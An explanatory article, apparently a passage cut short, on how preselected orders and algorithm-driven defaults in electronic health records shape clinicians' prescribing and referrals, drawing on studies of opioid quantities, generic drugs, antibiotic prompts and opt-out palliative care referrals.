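# Algorithmic recommendations as defaults in clinical and professional work

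## How a recommendation becomes a default

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians advice about a particular patient, such as a drug warning, a risk estimate or a suggested order. It usually runs inside the electronic health record (EHR), the system in which clinicians read notes and place orders. Judges, caseworkers and other professionals use comparable tools. Many of these tools also tick the box, fill in the dose, place the referral or draft the reply. The result is a default, an option that takes effect if the professional does nothing to change it. Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, used almost the same definition in 2007, when it announced an article in which Scott Halpern, Peter Ubel and David Asch called for medicine to borrow the use of defaults from marketing.

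Professionals sometimes follow an algorithmic recommendation because they trust its accuracy and sometimes because it is the default. The two kinds of compliance look the same in a hospital's records.

### One screen in four versions

Suppose a doctor admits a patient with pneumonia and opens the page for ordering antibiotics. A model has used the patient's record to estimate a 4 percent risk that the infection involves bacteria resistant to standard drugs. The table shows four ways the hospital could build the page. Ceftriaxone, which appears in the table, is a standard antibiotic.

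| Version | What the page shows | The doctor signs without changing anything | The doctor closes the page and forgets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score alone | 4% risk, empty order field | No antibiotic | No antibiotic |
| Written recommendation | 4% risk, "ceftriaxone recommended", empty order field | No antibiotic | No antibiotic |
| Ticked order | The same, with ceftriaxone already ticked | Ceftriaxone | No antibiotic |
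| Order that stands unless cancelled | The same, with the ceftriaxone order already placed | Ceftriaxone | Ceftriaxone |

The 4 percent is a prediction, an algorithm's estimate of a fact or risk with no action attached. "Ceftriaxone recommended" is a recommendation, an action the system proposes, whether or not it is preselected. Someone has to judge how much risk is tolerable before a prediction can be turned into a recommendation.

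A recommendation becomes a default when the system ticks the order in advance, but the default is weak because the doctor still has to sign. With an opt-out order, the system places the order itself, and it goes ahead unless a clinician cancels it, even if the doctor never looks at the page again.

The last three rows contain the same medical information and differ only in what happens if the doctor does nothing. A doctor who responded only to the medical information would therefore prescribe the same drug in all three.

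The example simplifies a real prompt. *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Pneumonia*, by Gohil, Septimus and colleagues, reports INSPIRE, a 2024 trial that randomized 59 US community hospitals. When a clinician outside intensive care ordered an extended-spectrum antibiotic (one that also covers resistant bacteria) for pneumonia during a patient's first three days in hospital, the software estimated the patient's risk of infection with the resistant bacteria relevant to that drug. It recorded this estimate in both groups of hospitals, but only the intervention hospitals displayed a prompt if the risk was below 10 percent. The prompt recommended a standard antibiotic and let the clinician switch to ceftriaxone with one click. Clinicians could decline and keep their own order. INSPIRE's prompt therefore belongs somewhere between the second and third rows, because accepting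 it took very little effort but ceftriaxone was not ordered automatically.

The first two rows can also overlap. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) points out that a doctor may read a high risk score as a recommendation to test, even if no recommendation is displayed. Albright's study of bail decisions places such tools on a spectrum from predictions to rules.

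### The forms defaults take at work

The most familiar form is an item already ticked in an order set, a grouped list of orders for one situation. Raban, Gates and colleagues (2023) collected hospital examples in *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*. One hospital preselected a weight measurement and a breathing test in its order set for asthma admissions. Another changed the blood count after a transfusion from "optional" to "preselected". Hospitals can also remove a preselection, as one did for continuous heart monitoring.

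Some defaults set an amount or duration, such as an opioid discharge prescription pre-filled with 10 or 20 tablets, or an antibiotic order that stops automatically after 48 hours. Raban and colleagues also describe an opt-out order, an antiseptic mouthwash automatically included in an admission order set. A default can also determine what a clinician sees, as when one laboratory stopped reporting urine culture results by default for patients without catheters.

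Pre-population means filling a field, label or text with a machine's suggestion before the professional has acted. For example, a clinician may be given a draft reply to a patient's message that can be sent unchanged. Alerts can also carry a default when they open with a response already filled in, which the user can accept by pressing a key. *The impact of computerised physician order entry and clinical decision support*, a study of hospital pharmacists and physicians, treats auto-completed and auto-populated orders as forms of decision support. Physicians at the study's sites sometimes accepted incorrect orders of this kind, which added to the pharmacists' work.

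Other forms preselect nothing but still favor one answer. A page may accept the recommendation in one click but open a text box when the professional rejects it. Requiring a written reason for overriding, known as accountable justification, makes the recommendation harder to reject. INSPIRE's one-click swap instead encouraged agreement by making the recommendation easier to accept.

The natural comparison for all of these is active choice, where the screen has nothing preselected and the user must pick an option. Reviews classify active choice differently. *Systematic review of clinician-directed nudges in healthcare contexts* (Last, Buttenheim and colleagues) separates default options from prompts that "enable choice", such as a request to accept or cancel an order for influenza vaccination. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*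 groups active choice, preselected options and order sets under one heading, "change choice defaults". A success rate for "defaults" may therefore include screens that had no preset, which is worth checking before comparing two reviews.

A hospital committee may choose the default, or a software vendor may ship a quantity that nobody at the hospital discussed. A fixed rule may set the same default for every patient, or a learned model may vary it by patient. These sources can be combined, as in INSPIRE, where a model estimated the risk and an expert panel recommended the 10 percent threshold that turned the estimate into advice. *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients With Cancer Hospitalized With Infection* (Gohil, Avery and colleagues, 2026) describes the models used across INSPIRE's four trials as classification and regression trees, which sort patients into risk groups through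 a series of splits. The models assessed more than 60 variables, using data on 927,008 patients. Clinicians could override the prompt for any reason.

The distinction between fixed and learned defaults matters for trust. Raban and colleagues' review excluded studies of predictive algorithms, so it covers simpler presets. If a prescription opens at 10 tablets for every patient, a doctor who leaves the number unchanged has no estimate about that patient to defer to.

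### Where the idea comes from

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) named the underlying tendency in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*. They gave 486 students, mostly first-year MBA students, a questionnaire of hypothetical decisions worded in two ways. The neutral wording presented every option as new, while the other presented one option as already in place.

In one question, students chose how to invest a hypothetical inheritance. In the status quo versions, the money was already invested, and the text stated that the costs of switching were insignificant. With four options, 32 percent chose municipal bonds under the neutral wording. That share rose to 47 percent when the money was already in municipal bonds and fell to 21 percent when it was in something else. The groups were small (the 47 percent figure comes from a group of 19 students), but the pattern held across most of the questions.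 Pooling them, Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated that an option that would split the choices evenly with one rival draws about 59 percent when it is the status quo, and that one of four equally popular options draws 38.5 percent instead of 25. Unpopular options gained the most from being the status quo, and the bias weakened as people's preferences grew stronger.

Another question more closely resembles a preset dose. Students playing a water commissioner had to allocate water to a town during a drought, knowing what the previous commissioner had allotted. Raising that figure from 100,000 to 300,000 acre-feet raised the average allocation from 153,000 to 200,000, so it influenced the students' answers but didn't determine them. None of these choices involved real money or work, but Samuelson and Zeckhauser also found the bias in employees' actual choices of health plans and retirement investments.

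Defaults became widely known through research on organ donation. *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019), a review of donation policy, opens with a 2003 study in which the behavioral scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be donors. Consent was 42 percent when people had to opt in, 82 percent when they had to opt out, and 79 percent when they had to choose with no default. Changing the answer took one mouse click, so physical effort can explain little of the gap.

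The difference between countries was far larger. Consent rates ranged from 4 to 28 percent in Europe's opt-in countries and from 86 to nearly 100 percent in its opt-out countries, where opting out could require forms, phone calls and letters. Johnson and Goldstein estimated a smaller effect on actual donation, with an opt-out default raising donors from 14.1 to 16.4 per million people. According to the 2019 review, presumed consent is one factor among many in donation rates.

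Johnson and Goldstein offered three explanations for why people keep defaults. People may take the default as a suggestion from the policymaker, accepting it takes no effort, and giving up the existing state feels like a loss. All three apply to professional software, where professionals may also accept a recommendation because it gives them new information.

### Four routes to the same order

When people say that a doctor trusts a tool, they usually mean that it influences her through the information it provides. The doctor in the pneumonia example suspects a resistant infection, but the model's 4 percent estimate, which draws on years of culture results from the same hospital, changes her mind. It would do so wherever it appeared in the table.

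Effort is the time, clicks, thought or explanation it takes to change the default. Suppose the doctor mildly prefers another drug, but ordering it means searching a menu and entering a new dose while five patients wait, so she signs the page as it is.

Implied endorsement is the inference that whoever set the default thinks it is the right choice. A new resident who has never read the hospital's pneumonia policy may see ceftriaxone already ticked and assume the policy recommends it. That can be a sensible guess, but it is about the people who built the page, and the resident could make it even if no model had assessed the patient.

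Reference dependence means judging outcomes as gains or losses relative to the recommended option, so that errors made against it weigh more. McLaughlin and Spiess model a decision-maker who bears an extra loss when a decision both departs from the recommendation and turns out wrong. Suppose the doctor replaces the ceftriaxone with a broader drug, and the patient develops *C. difficile*, a gut infection that such drugs make more likely. She may dread that outcome more than a colleague who chose the same drug with no default in place. She may fear an audit, or the loss may simply feel worse. By contrast, every change to the default takes effort, even one that proves right. *Decision Science Can Inform Clinical Trade-Offs Regarding Cardiotoxic Cancer Treatments* notes that departing from a default both takes effort and increases personal responsibility.

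*Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, in Behavioral Scientist, lists "ease, endorsement and endowment" as the channels through which defaults work. These correspond closely to effort, implied endorsement and reference dependence.

### Why an adherence rate cannot separate them

Adherence means that the final decision matches the recommendation, whatever the reason, and an override means that it does not. Suppose 85 of 100 pneumonia patients receive the recommended ceftriaxone, and 60 would have received it without any tool. Adherence would be 85 percent in a hospital where the doctors of the other 25 learned something from the tool's estimate, and also in one where those doctors did not think making a change was worth the extra clicks.

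If the model began to miss resistant infections, doctors who had followed its estimate for its accuracy would have grounds to stop once they noticed, but doctors who had left the box ticked to save time might carry on much as before. That would be over-adherence, which means following a recommendation more often than its information justifies.

Counting accepted prompts can also mislead because it misses changes in prescribing that happen before a prompt appears. In INSPIRE's pneumonia trial, days of extended-spectrum treatment fell by 28.4 percent relative to the comparison hospitals. Much of that drop came from clinicians' initial choices. They first chose an extended-spectrum drug for 26.1 percent of patients in the intervention hospitals, against 35.5 percent in the others. The prompt appeared only after such an order, so many clinicians had already changed their prescribing before it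 could appear for that patient. They may have learned from earlier prompts, or from the education and feedback reports introduced with them.

Interviews with surgeons also leave open why defaults influence prescribing. *Surgeons’ Perspectives on Changing the Default Number of Doses for Opioid Prescriptions* reports interviews with 16 ear, nose and throat surgeons after the default on their opioid prescriptions dropped from 30 doses to 12. None of them knew about the change. Ten had since written at least one prescription for 12 doses, though some of those ten believed they had not. Some surgeons said defaults are powerful because they are easy to use. Others said they trusted the default as a guide to appropriate practice, and a few expected this guidance to matter most to inexperienced clinicians.

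## What happens to clinicians' orders when the preset changes

Hospitals can measure a default's effect on prescribing, which interviews cannot do, by changing the default and counting the orders. One hospital's order set for transfusions included an optional box for a platelet count, a blood test that can show whether a transfusion of platelets (the cells that help blood clot) has worked. Clinicians ordered the test after 7 percent of platelet transfusions. When the hospital ticked the box in advance, the figure rose to 59.4 percent, and when it removed the tick, the figure fell to 7.5 percent. Raban and colleagues, who include the case in their review, report that the researchers removed the tick to confirm that the default was driving the orders.

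Few things other than the tick would explain a rise followed by an almost complete fall, though a new guideline or a change in patients might explain the rise alone. Clinicians may have taken the tick as the hospital's advice, even though no algorithm had assessed these patients.

### Heart monitoring, generic drugs and longer prescriptions

Another hospital stopped preselecting telemetry (continuous heart-rhythm monitoring) in the version of the admission order set used by trainee doctors on its general medicine service. In a comparison covering 1,163 patients, these doctors ordered telemetry for 79.1 percent of patients in the 8.5 months before the change and 21.3 percent in the 7.5 months after. Telemetry use did not change significantly among patients whose doctors used two other order sets, where the defaults stayed the same. A hospital-wide campaign against unnecessary monitoring would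 probably have reduced telemetry use among those patients too.

The University of Pennsylvania's health system tried two defaults to encourage generic drugs. In the earlier design, a doctor who searched for a brand-name drug saw only the generic equivalents and had to click another tab to find the brands. *Generic medication prescription rates after health system-wide redesign of default options* (2016) reports that this increased generic prescribing by 5.4 percentage points. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, which rates the study's quality as strong, reports increases of 10.5 points for beta blockers and 4 points for statins, relative to a comparison group. The estimated increase for proton-pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid, was 2.1 points, but the true effect could have been zero.

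In November 2014 the health system added a checkbox labeled "dispense as written" to the prescription screen. Unless the doctor ticked it, the prescription was for the generic drug. Penn Medicine reports that the generic share of prescriptions for 10 common conditions rose from 75 percent to more than 98 percent.

The checkbox probably had the larger effect because it required less of doctors. In the earlier design, they still had to pick a product from a list, and those who wanted the brand could find it there. With the checkbox, a doctor could keep choosing the brand name out of habit and the patient would still get the generic. The 98 percent figure therefore shows that doctors seldom cared enough about the brand to tick the box, but it doesn't show that they changed their minds about generics or even noticed the new box.

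The same health system later made 90 days' supply the default for primary care prescriptions of statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs. *Change in Default Prescription Length and Statin Prescribing Behavior* (Mehta, Fanaroff and colleagues, 2025) compared 5,698 prescriptions from before the change with 18,530 from after it. The share written for 90 days rose from 70.7 to 91.7 percent. The adjusted increase was 20.3 percentage points relative to levothyroxine, a thyroid drug whose default didn't change.

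### How many opioid tablets

Researchers have studied numerical defaults most closely for opioids, because patients often have leftover tablets that they or others can misuse. Researchers can also measure the effect of a default number more finely than that of a ticked box, because doctors can move part of the way toward a number.

In *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults*, Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues (2021) randomized 32 primary care sites and four emergency departments at Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx. Half the sites received a default of 10 tablets for new opioid prescriptions. The others kept their existing settings, usually 30 tablets or a blank field. The trial covered 490 prescribers and 21,331 patients.

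At the sites with the new default, the share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer rose by almost 16 percentage points, from 38.3 to 54.1 percent. The share also rose at the comparison sites, from 28.4 to 36.0 percent, because opioid prescribing was already becoming more cautious. After adjustment, the default accounted for 7.6 points, about half of what a simple before-and-after comparison would have shown. The effect was 2 points larger in months 6 to 18 than in the first six months.

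The effect on the average number of tablets is less certain. Bachhuber and colleagues estimate a reduction of 2.1 tablets per prescription after adjusting for differences between sites, prescribers and patients. But the unadjusted average fell less at the sites with the new default (from 32.2 to 25.3 tablets) than at the comparison sites (from 45.1 to 34.7), so the estimate depends on the statistical model. The median, which a few very large prescriptions cannot distort, fell more with the new default (from 15 tablets to 10) than without it (from 15 to 12).

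A default can also make one quantity more common without reducing the average. *Association between electronic medical record implementation of default opioid prescription quantities* covers two emergency departments that replaced manual entry with a 10-tablet default. The share of prescriptions for 10 tablets rose from 20.6 to 43.3 percent, but Raban and colleagues report that the average number of tablets did not change significantly. Some doctors who accepted the default may otherwise have prescribed fewer tablets.

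The emergency physician Juan Carlos Montoy and colleagues compared default quantities for opioid prescriptions at two California hospitals, in an experiment described in HCPLive's *Altering EHR Settings Reduces Amount of Prescribed Opioids* (2020). They randomly assigned each four-week period a default of 5, 10 or 15 tablets, or an empty field. The emergency department staff did not know about the changes or the study. The analysis covered 4,320 prescriptions by 104 clinicians.

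Each additional tablet in the default added 0.19 tablets to the average prescription, or 0.08 in a model that included other variables. Raising the default by 10 tablets would add only one or two tablets. The students who played water commissioners for Samuelson and Zeckhauser responded slightly more, changing their allotments by about 0.24 units for each unit in the previous allotment. Montoy's clinicians also responded unevenly. They prescribed 1.8 fewer tablets with a default of 5 than with a default of either 10 or 15, and in one comparison they prescribed more tablets with the lower default.

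Hospitals can also remove the default. Lord, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults*, analyzed 2,468 prescriptions from an emergency department in Memphis that dropped a 20-tablet default in March 2018. The average prescription fell from 18.2 to 15.4 tablets. The study had no comparison group, and attention to opioid prescribing was growing at the time, so removing the default may explain only part of the decline, as in the Bronx. Lord and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which removing a default had little effect, and suggest that those hospitals' lower default of 15 tablets left less room for a reduction.

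### A painkiller ticked in advance

The opioid studies used defaults to reduce prescribing. Bongiovanni, Pletcher and colleagues (2023), in *Electronic health record intervention to increase use of NSAIDs as analgesia*, tried to increase the use of an alternative, non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs) such as ibuprofen, hoping that this would reduce opioid use. They randomized clinicians at three University of California, San Francisco hospitals when each clinician first opened the pain section of the admission order set. One group always found an NSAID order already ticked. The other group had to choose an NSAID themselves or click an option stating that the patient should not have one.

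The trial covered 9,595 hospital encounters. By the end of the first full hospital day, clinicians had ordered NSAIDs in 43 percent of encounters with the tick and 36 percent without it. Patients had received them in 34 and 30 percent, respectively.

The seven-point difference in NSAID orders is small next to the 58-point change in telemetry, partly because of the comparison group. Clinicians without the preset tick had to make an active choice, so they couldn't simply overlook the NSAID, whereas an unticked telemetry box is easy to miss. The trial therefore measured what a tick adds once everyone has to think about the order. However, requiring a decision did not raise orders in an earlier trial by the same research group, where clinicians ordered NSAIDs for 22 percent of patients with or without the requirement.

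NSAIDs can cause bleeding and kidney damage, and about a quarter of the patients had a recorded reason to avoid them, such as chronic kidney disease. A warning about such patients appeared below the order panel in both groups. Even so, clinicians ordered NSAIDs for these patients in 6.4 percent of all encounters with the tick, compared with 4.9 percent of all encounters without it.

Those percentages understate the problem because they cover all encounters, and in most of them an NSAID was acceptable. Among the patients who had a reason to avoid NSAIDs, the trial's counts give ordering rates of about 25 percent with the tick and 18 percent without it. Among everyone else, the rates were about 49 and 43 percent. The default raised ordering by roughly as much for patients who should probably not have had the drug as for those who could take it. Bongiovanni and colleagues found no clear increase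 in kidney injury, bleeding or death, but they recommend safety checks alongside such defaults.

### Taking an item off the list, or regrouping it

A hospital can also influence orders by changing which options appear on the page. *Use of defaults on an electronic prescribing tool* (Herbert, Bordeaux and colleagues, 2013) describes an intensive care unit in Bristol whose clinicians wanted to use less starch solution, a fluid given by drip, but kept giving it. In April 2009 the unit removed starch from the template that listed fluids for rapid infusion, though clinicians could still prescribe it elsewhere in the system. The average volume per patient fell from 480 ml to 21 ml. Raban and colleagues review what appears to be a later account of the same change, in which the share of patients receiving starch fell from 54.1 to 3.1 percent and stayed low for 42 months.

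*Reducing two unit red cell transfusions on the oncology ward* (2019) describes a similar problem on a cancer ward. The team tried to get doctors to give one unit of red cells at a time instead of two, but presentations, memos and posters failed. The team then arranged to be notified of every two-unit transfusion as it happened, and traced the overwhelming majority to standing orders in an admission order set. After the hospital removed the order sets containing those orders, single units rose to 86 percent of transfusions and stayed there for 17 months. The staff may have agreed with giving single units all along, since the old order set kept generating two-unit transfusions whatever they thought.

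Raban and colleagues describe several other removals. One hospital replaced combined opioid tablets with non-opioid drugs in its order set for patients recovering from a cesarean, and opioid use per stay fell by 75 percent. An emergency department shortened its list of frequently ordered urine tests, and the daily rate of urine cultures fell by 46.6 percent. Removing information can also reduce treatment. When the laboratory mentioned earlier stopped automatically reporting urine cultures for patients without catheters, antibiotic treatment of patients who had bacteria in their urine but no symptoms fell by 36 percentage points, though the plausible range was wide, from 15 to 57 points.

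Regrouping a menu can change choices even when every option stays available. In a survey experiment, 84 primary care clinicians in the Chicago area chose treatments for seven hypothetical patients with respiratory infections. When a patient did not need an antibiotic, some clinicians saw a menu that listed over-the-counter remedies individually and grouped the prescription drugs together, while others saw the reverse. For patients who did need an antibiotic, the menus varied the grouping of narrow-spectrum and broad-spectrum drugs in the same way. Grouping the more aggressive treatments reduced the share of clinicians choosing them by 11.5 percentage points, with a plausible range of 2.9 to 20.1. The layout itself seems to have mattered, since no option was preselected and opening a group in a questionnaire takes little work. The patients were fictional and only about half of the invited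 clinicians took part, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a working clinic.

Adding an option or moving it up the list has changed orders less reliably. *The Impact of Changes to an Electronic Admission Order Set on Prescribing* (2020) reports on an intensive care unit that added regularly scheduled acetaminophen to its admission order set, where the drug had previously appeared only as an as-needed order. Raban and colleagues report that the share of patients with a scheduled order remained at zero. Use of a newly added type of stomach-protecting drug rose from no patients to 20 percent. Use of one intravenous fluid fell after the unit moved it to the top of its list, probably because the later patients needed less fluid.

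### Where the effect shrinks

A default can do little to increase the use of an order that most clinicians already place. Mehta and colleagues found larger effects for patient groups that had been less likely to receive 90-day statin prescriptions. The gap between Hispanic and non-Hispanic White patients narrowed from 19.9 to 6.9 points, and differences by income and insurance disappeared. In *Effect of an Electronic Health Record “Nudge” on Opioid Prescribing*, Ancker, Gossey and colleagues (2020) likewise found that a redesigned opioid order had an effect only where the baseline was low.

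Percentage points can make this pattern look simpler than it is, so the last column of the table divides each increase by the largest increase possible. The result is the share of orders missing under the old default that clinicians placed after it changed.

| Default | Without it | With it | Increase in points | Share of missing orders gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight measurement, asthma admissions | 79.2% | 94.8% | 15.6 | 75% |
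| Breathing test, asthma admissions | 18.8% | 55.9% | 37.1 | 46% |
| Platelet count after transfusion | 7.0% | 59.4% | 52.4 | 56% |
| Red cell test after transfusion | 8.3% | 57.5% | 49.2 | 54% |
| Antiseptic mouthwash in an admission order set | 55.3% | 90.4% | 35.1 | 79% |
| Generic drug with opt-out checkbox | 75% | 98% | 23 | 92% |
| 90-day statin supply | 70.7% | 91.7% | 21.0 | 72% |
| NSAID on admission | 36% | 43% | 7 | 11% |

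The two asthma orders were in the same order set. Orders for the breathing test rose by more percentage points, but the default recovered a larger share of the missing weight orders. This is probably because nearly everyone agreed that patients should be weighed, so most of the missing orders were oversights that a tick could fix. Clinicians who had not been ordering the breathing test may have had doubts about it, and many still did not order it. The NSAID trial is the extreme case, since clinicians in both groups had to consider the drug. Many of their patients also had reasons not to take it, so ordering it for every patient would be dangerous.

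Established habits also limit what a default can do. In Memphis, senior surgeons and emergency doctors at every level prescribed about five fewer tablets per prescription after the hospital removed the 20-tablet default. Surgical residents cut back by only an estimated 0.3 tablets. Lord and colleagues think it more likely that the old default had shaped the residents' habits than that 20 tablets suited their patients, since the senior surgeons treated similar patients and did cut back. If so, a default can keep influencing prescriptions after a hospital removes it.

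Clinicians can also return to an old routine after a preset changes. One hospital in the review by Raban and colleagues removed the order that repeated blood tests every day, so doctors had to order each day's tests separately. Testing fell by 8.5 percent but returned to its earlier level within a year.

Clinicians override defaults more often when they see a medical reason to. Doctors who prescribed Synthroid, a brand of levothyroxine, opted out of the generic 22 percent of the time, compared with about 2 percent for most other drugs. Penn Medicine attributes this to differences in hormone levels between the brand and the generic. About 8 percent of statin prescriptions were still for 30 days, presumably for reasons specific to the patient.

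The Center for Advanced Hindsight's *Better Medicine by Default* summarizes an experiment in which medical residents received order sets with either everything or nothing ticked. Those who started with everything ticked ordered more items the patient didn't need, and those who started with nothing ticked left out more items the patient did need. Residents corrected the default when a mistake would have had extreme consequences but often left it alone when little was at risk.

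How strongly doctors feel about a choice helps to explain why the results vary. Defaults changed telemetry orders by 58 percentage points and statin supplies by 20 in studies with comparison groups, so weak study design does not fully account for the variation. Few doctors mind much whether a prescription lasts 30 or 90 days, but they do have views about how much pain a patient is in and whether a painkiller is safe. In the two large painkiller trials, the default changed about 7 percent of prescriptions or encounters.

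### How good the studies are

Raban and colleagues reviewed 18 studies, eight of which changed a default. Those eight studies tested nine default changes, and all nine moved orders in the intended direction. None of the eight was a randomized trial. Three had a serious risk of bias, three had a moderate risk, and two gave too little information to judge. The review's only randomized trial found that displaying the price of laboratory tests did not reduce orders. The only study in the review at low risk of bias concerned a pharmacist's note attached to a test result.

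Hospitals tend to change a default when they are already worried about a practice, and that worry can also lead to training, new rules or conversations among colleagues that change prescribing. A before-and-after comparison can't separate these effects from the effect of the default. Some studies also test several changes at once. In one, 36 percent of patients received an influenza vaccine after the hospital introduced preselected orders, compared with under 5 percent in the previous year's comparison group, but nurses began receiving reminders at the same time.

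Other reviews give similarly high success rates for nudges, which change how choices appear but leave every option open. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that 73 percent of the nudges in the review by Last, Buttenheim and colleagues significantly improved clinical decisions, and that the most effective ones often changed a default or narrowed the choices. *Nudging healthcare professionals in clinical settings* reports positive results for 84 percent of 43 nudges, and *A Systematic Review of Nudge Interventions to Optimize Medication Prescribing* for 16 of 20 interventions. These figures are weaker support than they look because the reviews partly count the same studies, a hospital whose new default failed has less reason to publish, and an improvement of 2 points can count as a success just as one of 50 can.

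A better comparison is the average effect of clinical decision support. Raban and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 108 studies in which such tools increased the share of patients receiving the desired care by 5.8 percentage points. The effects in the two randomized trials of painkiller defaults were only slightly larger, at about 7 points each.

Small early successes can also disappear in a larger trial. *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness*, published in June 2026, examines a randomized trial that aimed to reduce unnecessary treatment in older adults with diabetes. The trial's designers built six tools into the EHR, including a medication list with metformin and other recommended options at the top. In a pilot at two clinics, care that followed the guideline increased by about 5.1 percentage points, but the full trial found no effect. Placing a drug first on a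 list is weaker than preselecting it, so the result is better evidence about nudges in general than about true defaults.

In the review by Raban and colleagues, all three studies that followed a default change for a year or longer found that the effect lasted.

### From orders to patients

Most of these studies counted orders. The telemetry study could not show whether less monitoring had harmed or helped patients, and Mehta and colleagues did not measure whether patients with 90-day supplies took more of their statins. *Enhancing goals of care discussions*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found that nudged clinicians had 3.3 times the odds of documenting a conversation about a patient's goals for treatment, but documentation is less direct evidence of an effect on patients than the conversation itself.

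The opioid trials also measured patient outcomes, with mixed results. In the Bronx, the lower default did not significantly change how many patients needed another opioid prescription or visited an emergency department within 30 days. But for the more tightly regulated opioids (schedule II in US law), repeat prescriptions rose by 4.8 percentage points and emergency visits by 1.7 points, relative to the effect for other opioids. These analyses were exploratory, so they justify further study but don't prove that 10 tablets were too few. Prescribing fewer tablets doesn't necessarily reduce waste, either. *Experiences and Outcomes of Using e-Prescribing for Opioids* describes a study in which a default reduced the quantity prescribed but not the proportion of patients who used half or less of it.

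Bongiovanni and colleagues found no significant change in opioid use, and pain scores were very slightly higher in the group with the tick. NSAIDs could still reduce the need for opioids. The tick changed whether a patient received an NSAID in only about 4 percent of encounters, so any benefit to those patients would appear in the group average at about one twenty-fifth of its size. Even a trial of 9,595 encounters could easily miss an effect that small.

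Researchers can use the same arithmetic in reverse to learn whether a treatment works. Chapman, Bisset and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing ‘hard‐to‐fund’ research questions in bowel research*, propose trials that randomize the default between two accepted treatments and then follow the patients. Suppose 80 percent of patients receive a drug under one default and 20 percent under the other, and the first group needs 6 mg less morphine on average. Dividing 6 mg by 0.6, the difference in the proportion treated, gives an estimated reduction of 10 mg for the patients whose treatment depended on the default. Statisticians call the default an instrumental variable. The estimate is valid only if the default affects patients solely through the treatment they receive. If the default has half as much effect on which treatment patients receive, the trial needs roughly four times as many patients.

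A pilot trial in breast surgery already uses this design. It randomly removes gabapentin, a drug some surgeons add for pain relief, from the order template for some patients and measures how much morphine they need. Clinicians can still prescribe gabapentin to anyone. By the time Chapman and colleagues wrote, the trial had enrolled more than 450 patients, and more than 80 percent had received their template's default treatment.

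## Referrals that an algorithm places unless someone objects

When an algorithm picks the patient and the system places an opt-out order, the order can go ahead without any doctor considering it. Researchers have mostly tried this with referrals to palliative care, which relieves the symptoms and stress of serious illness and can accompany treatment meant to cure. Guidelines recommend it early in advanced cancer, but many oncologists still think of it as care for the last weeks of life.

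### From a weekly score to a nurse's call

*Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) reports BE-a-PAL, a trial of opt-out referrals. The researchers randomized 15 community cancer clinics in Tennessee, seven to opt-out referrals and eight to usual care. The patients had stage III or IV lung cancer or a digestive cancer other than colorectal cancer.

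Every Sunday, an algorithm scored patients with appointments in the coming week. The algorithm was a points system adapted from national palliative care guidelines, not a machine-learned model. Patients with stage IV cancer needed at least one point to qualify, and those with stage III needed at least two. A research staff member then checked each chart and removed patients whose score was wrong, who had died or entered hospice, or who already had a palliative care visit booked.

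In the opt-out clinics, the patient's oncology clinicians next received a message in their EHR inbox explaining why palliative care was appropriate. They could stop the referral by replying, and were asked to give a reason. This request, known as accountable justification, makes overriding take more effort. If nobody objected within 48 hours, a nurse coordinator phoned the patient, described palliative care from a script and offered a visit.

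The opt-out clinics had 296 eligible patients. Clinicians opted out 31 of them, and 166 of the remaining 265 agreed to a visit. Within 12 weeks, 130 of the 296 patients (43.9 percent) had completed a palliative care visit, compared with 22 of 266 (8.3 percent) in the control clinics.

If the oncologist did not object, the only result was a phone call, and the patient still had to agree. In The ASCO Post's *How Embedding an Algorithm-Based Referral System Into Electronic Health Records Is Increasing*, Parikh said that the barrier lies with clinicians rather than patients, because clinicians raise palliative care too late and undersell it. The low rate in the control clinics supports this view. But once referral was the default, patients turned down three times as many referrals as clinicians did.

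The default also narrowed differences between patient groups. In the control clinics, 5.5 percent of lung cancer patients and 17.2 percent of those with digestive cancers completed a visit. In the opt-out clinics, the figures were 43.3 and 46.2 percent. Defaults for statin prescriptions had a similar effect, with the largest gains among patients who had been undertreated.

The benefit to patients is less clear. Among those who died during the trial, 6 of 92 in the opt-out clinics received chemotherapy or similar drugs in their last 14 days, compared with 14 of 87 in the control clinics. Guidelines consider such late treatment poor care, but the numbers are small and the difference was of borderline statistical significance. Quality of life did not differ between the groups, though about half of the patients who completed the first survey were missing from the last one.

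### What a doctor's silence shows

Clinicians let 89.5 percent of the referrals go ahead. Parikh and colleagues consider this a promising sign that clinicians found the system acceptable. That may be right, but a clinician can find the system acceptable without agreeing with each referral. An oncologist who didn't object may have agreed, thought the referral harmless because the patient could refuse, disagreed too mildly to write a reason, or never opened the message.

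The opt-out rate is the share of messages clinicians read multiplied by the share of those they objected to. If they read every message, they objected to 10.5 percent of the referrals they considered. If they read only half, they objected to 21 percent, and if they read a quarter, 42 percent. The trial's results would look the same in all three cases. An EHR can record whether someone opened a message, which would narrow the range, although people also open messages without reading them.

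The patients whom clinicians opted out did not differ meaningfully from the rest, although clinicians who weighed each referral might be expected to opt out those who needed palliative care least. The default also increased completed visits by about the same amount for patients with low and high scores. Among patients with a score of 3 or less, 7.8 percent completed a visit in the control clinics and 43.6 percent did in the opt-out clinics. Among those with higher scores, the figures were 9.5 and 44.9 percent.

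We would expect this if clinicians let most messages pass without much thought, but it is weak evidence that they did. With only 31 opt-outs, the comparison could have missed all but large differences. Clinicians may also have known things that the records did not capture. Their most common reasons for opting out were that the patient's symptoms or condition were not serious enough (12 patients), that something about the patient was a barrier (7), or that it was too early (7). Visits also barely rose with the score in the control clinics, where oncologists made the referrals themselves, so an oncologist can evidently think about a patient and reach a judgment that has little to do with the score.

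Because the staff had checked charts and removed patients with wrong scores before any message went out, clinicians had few obvious errors to catch. A clinic that dropped the chart check to save money could not count on its doctors to catch those errors by objecting.

### A default with a nurse attached

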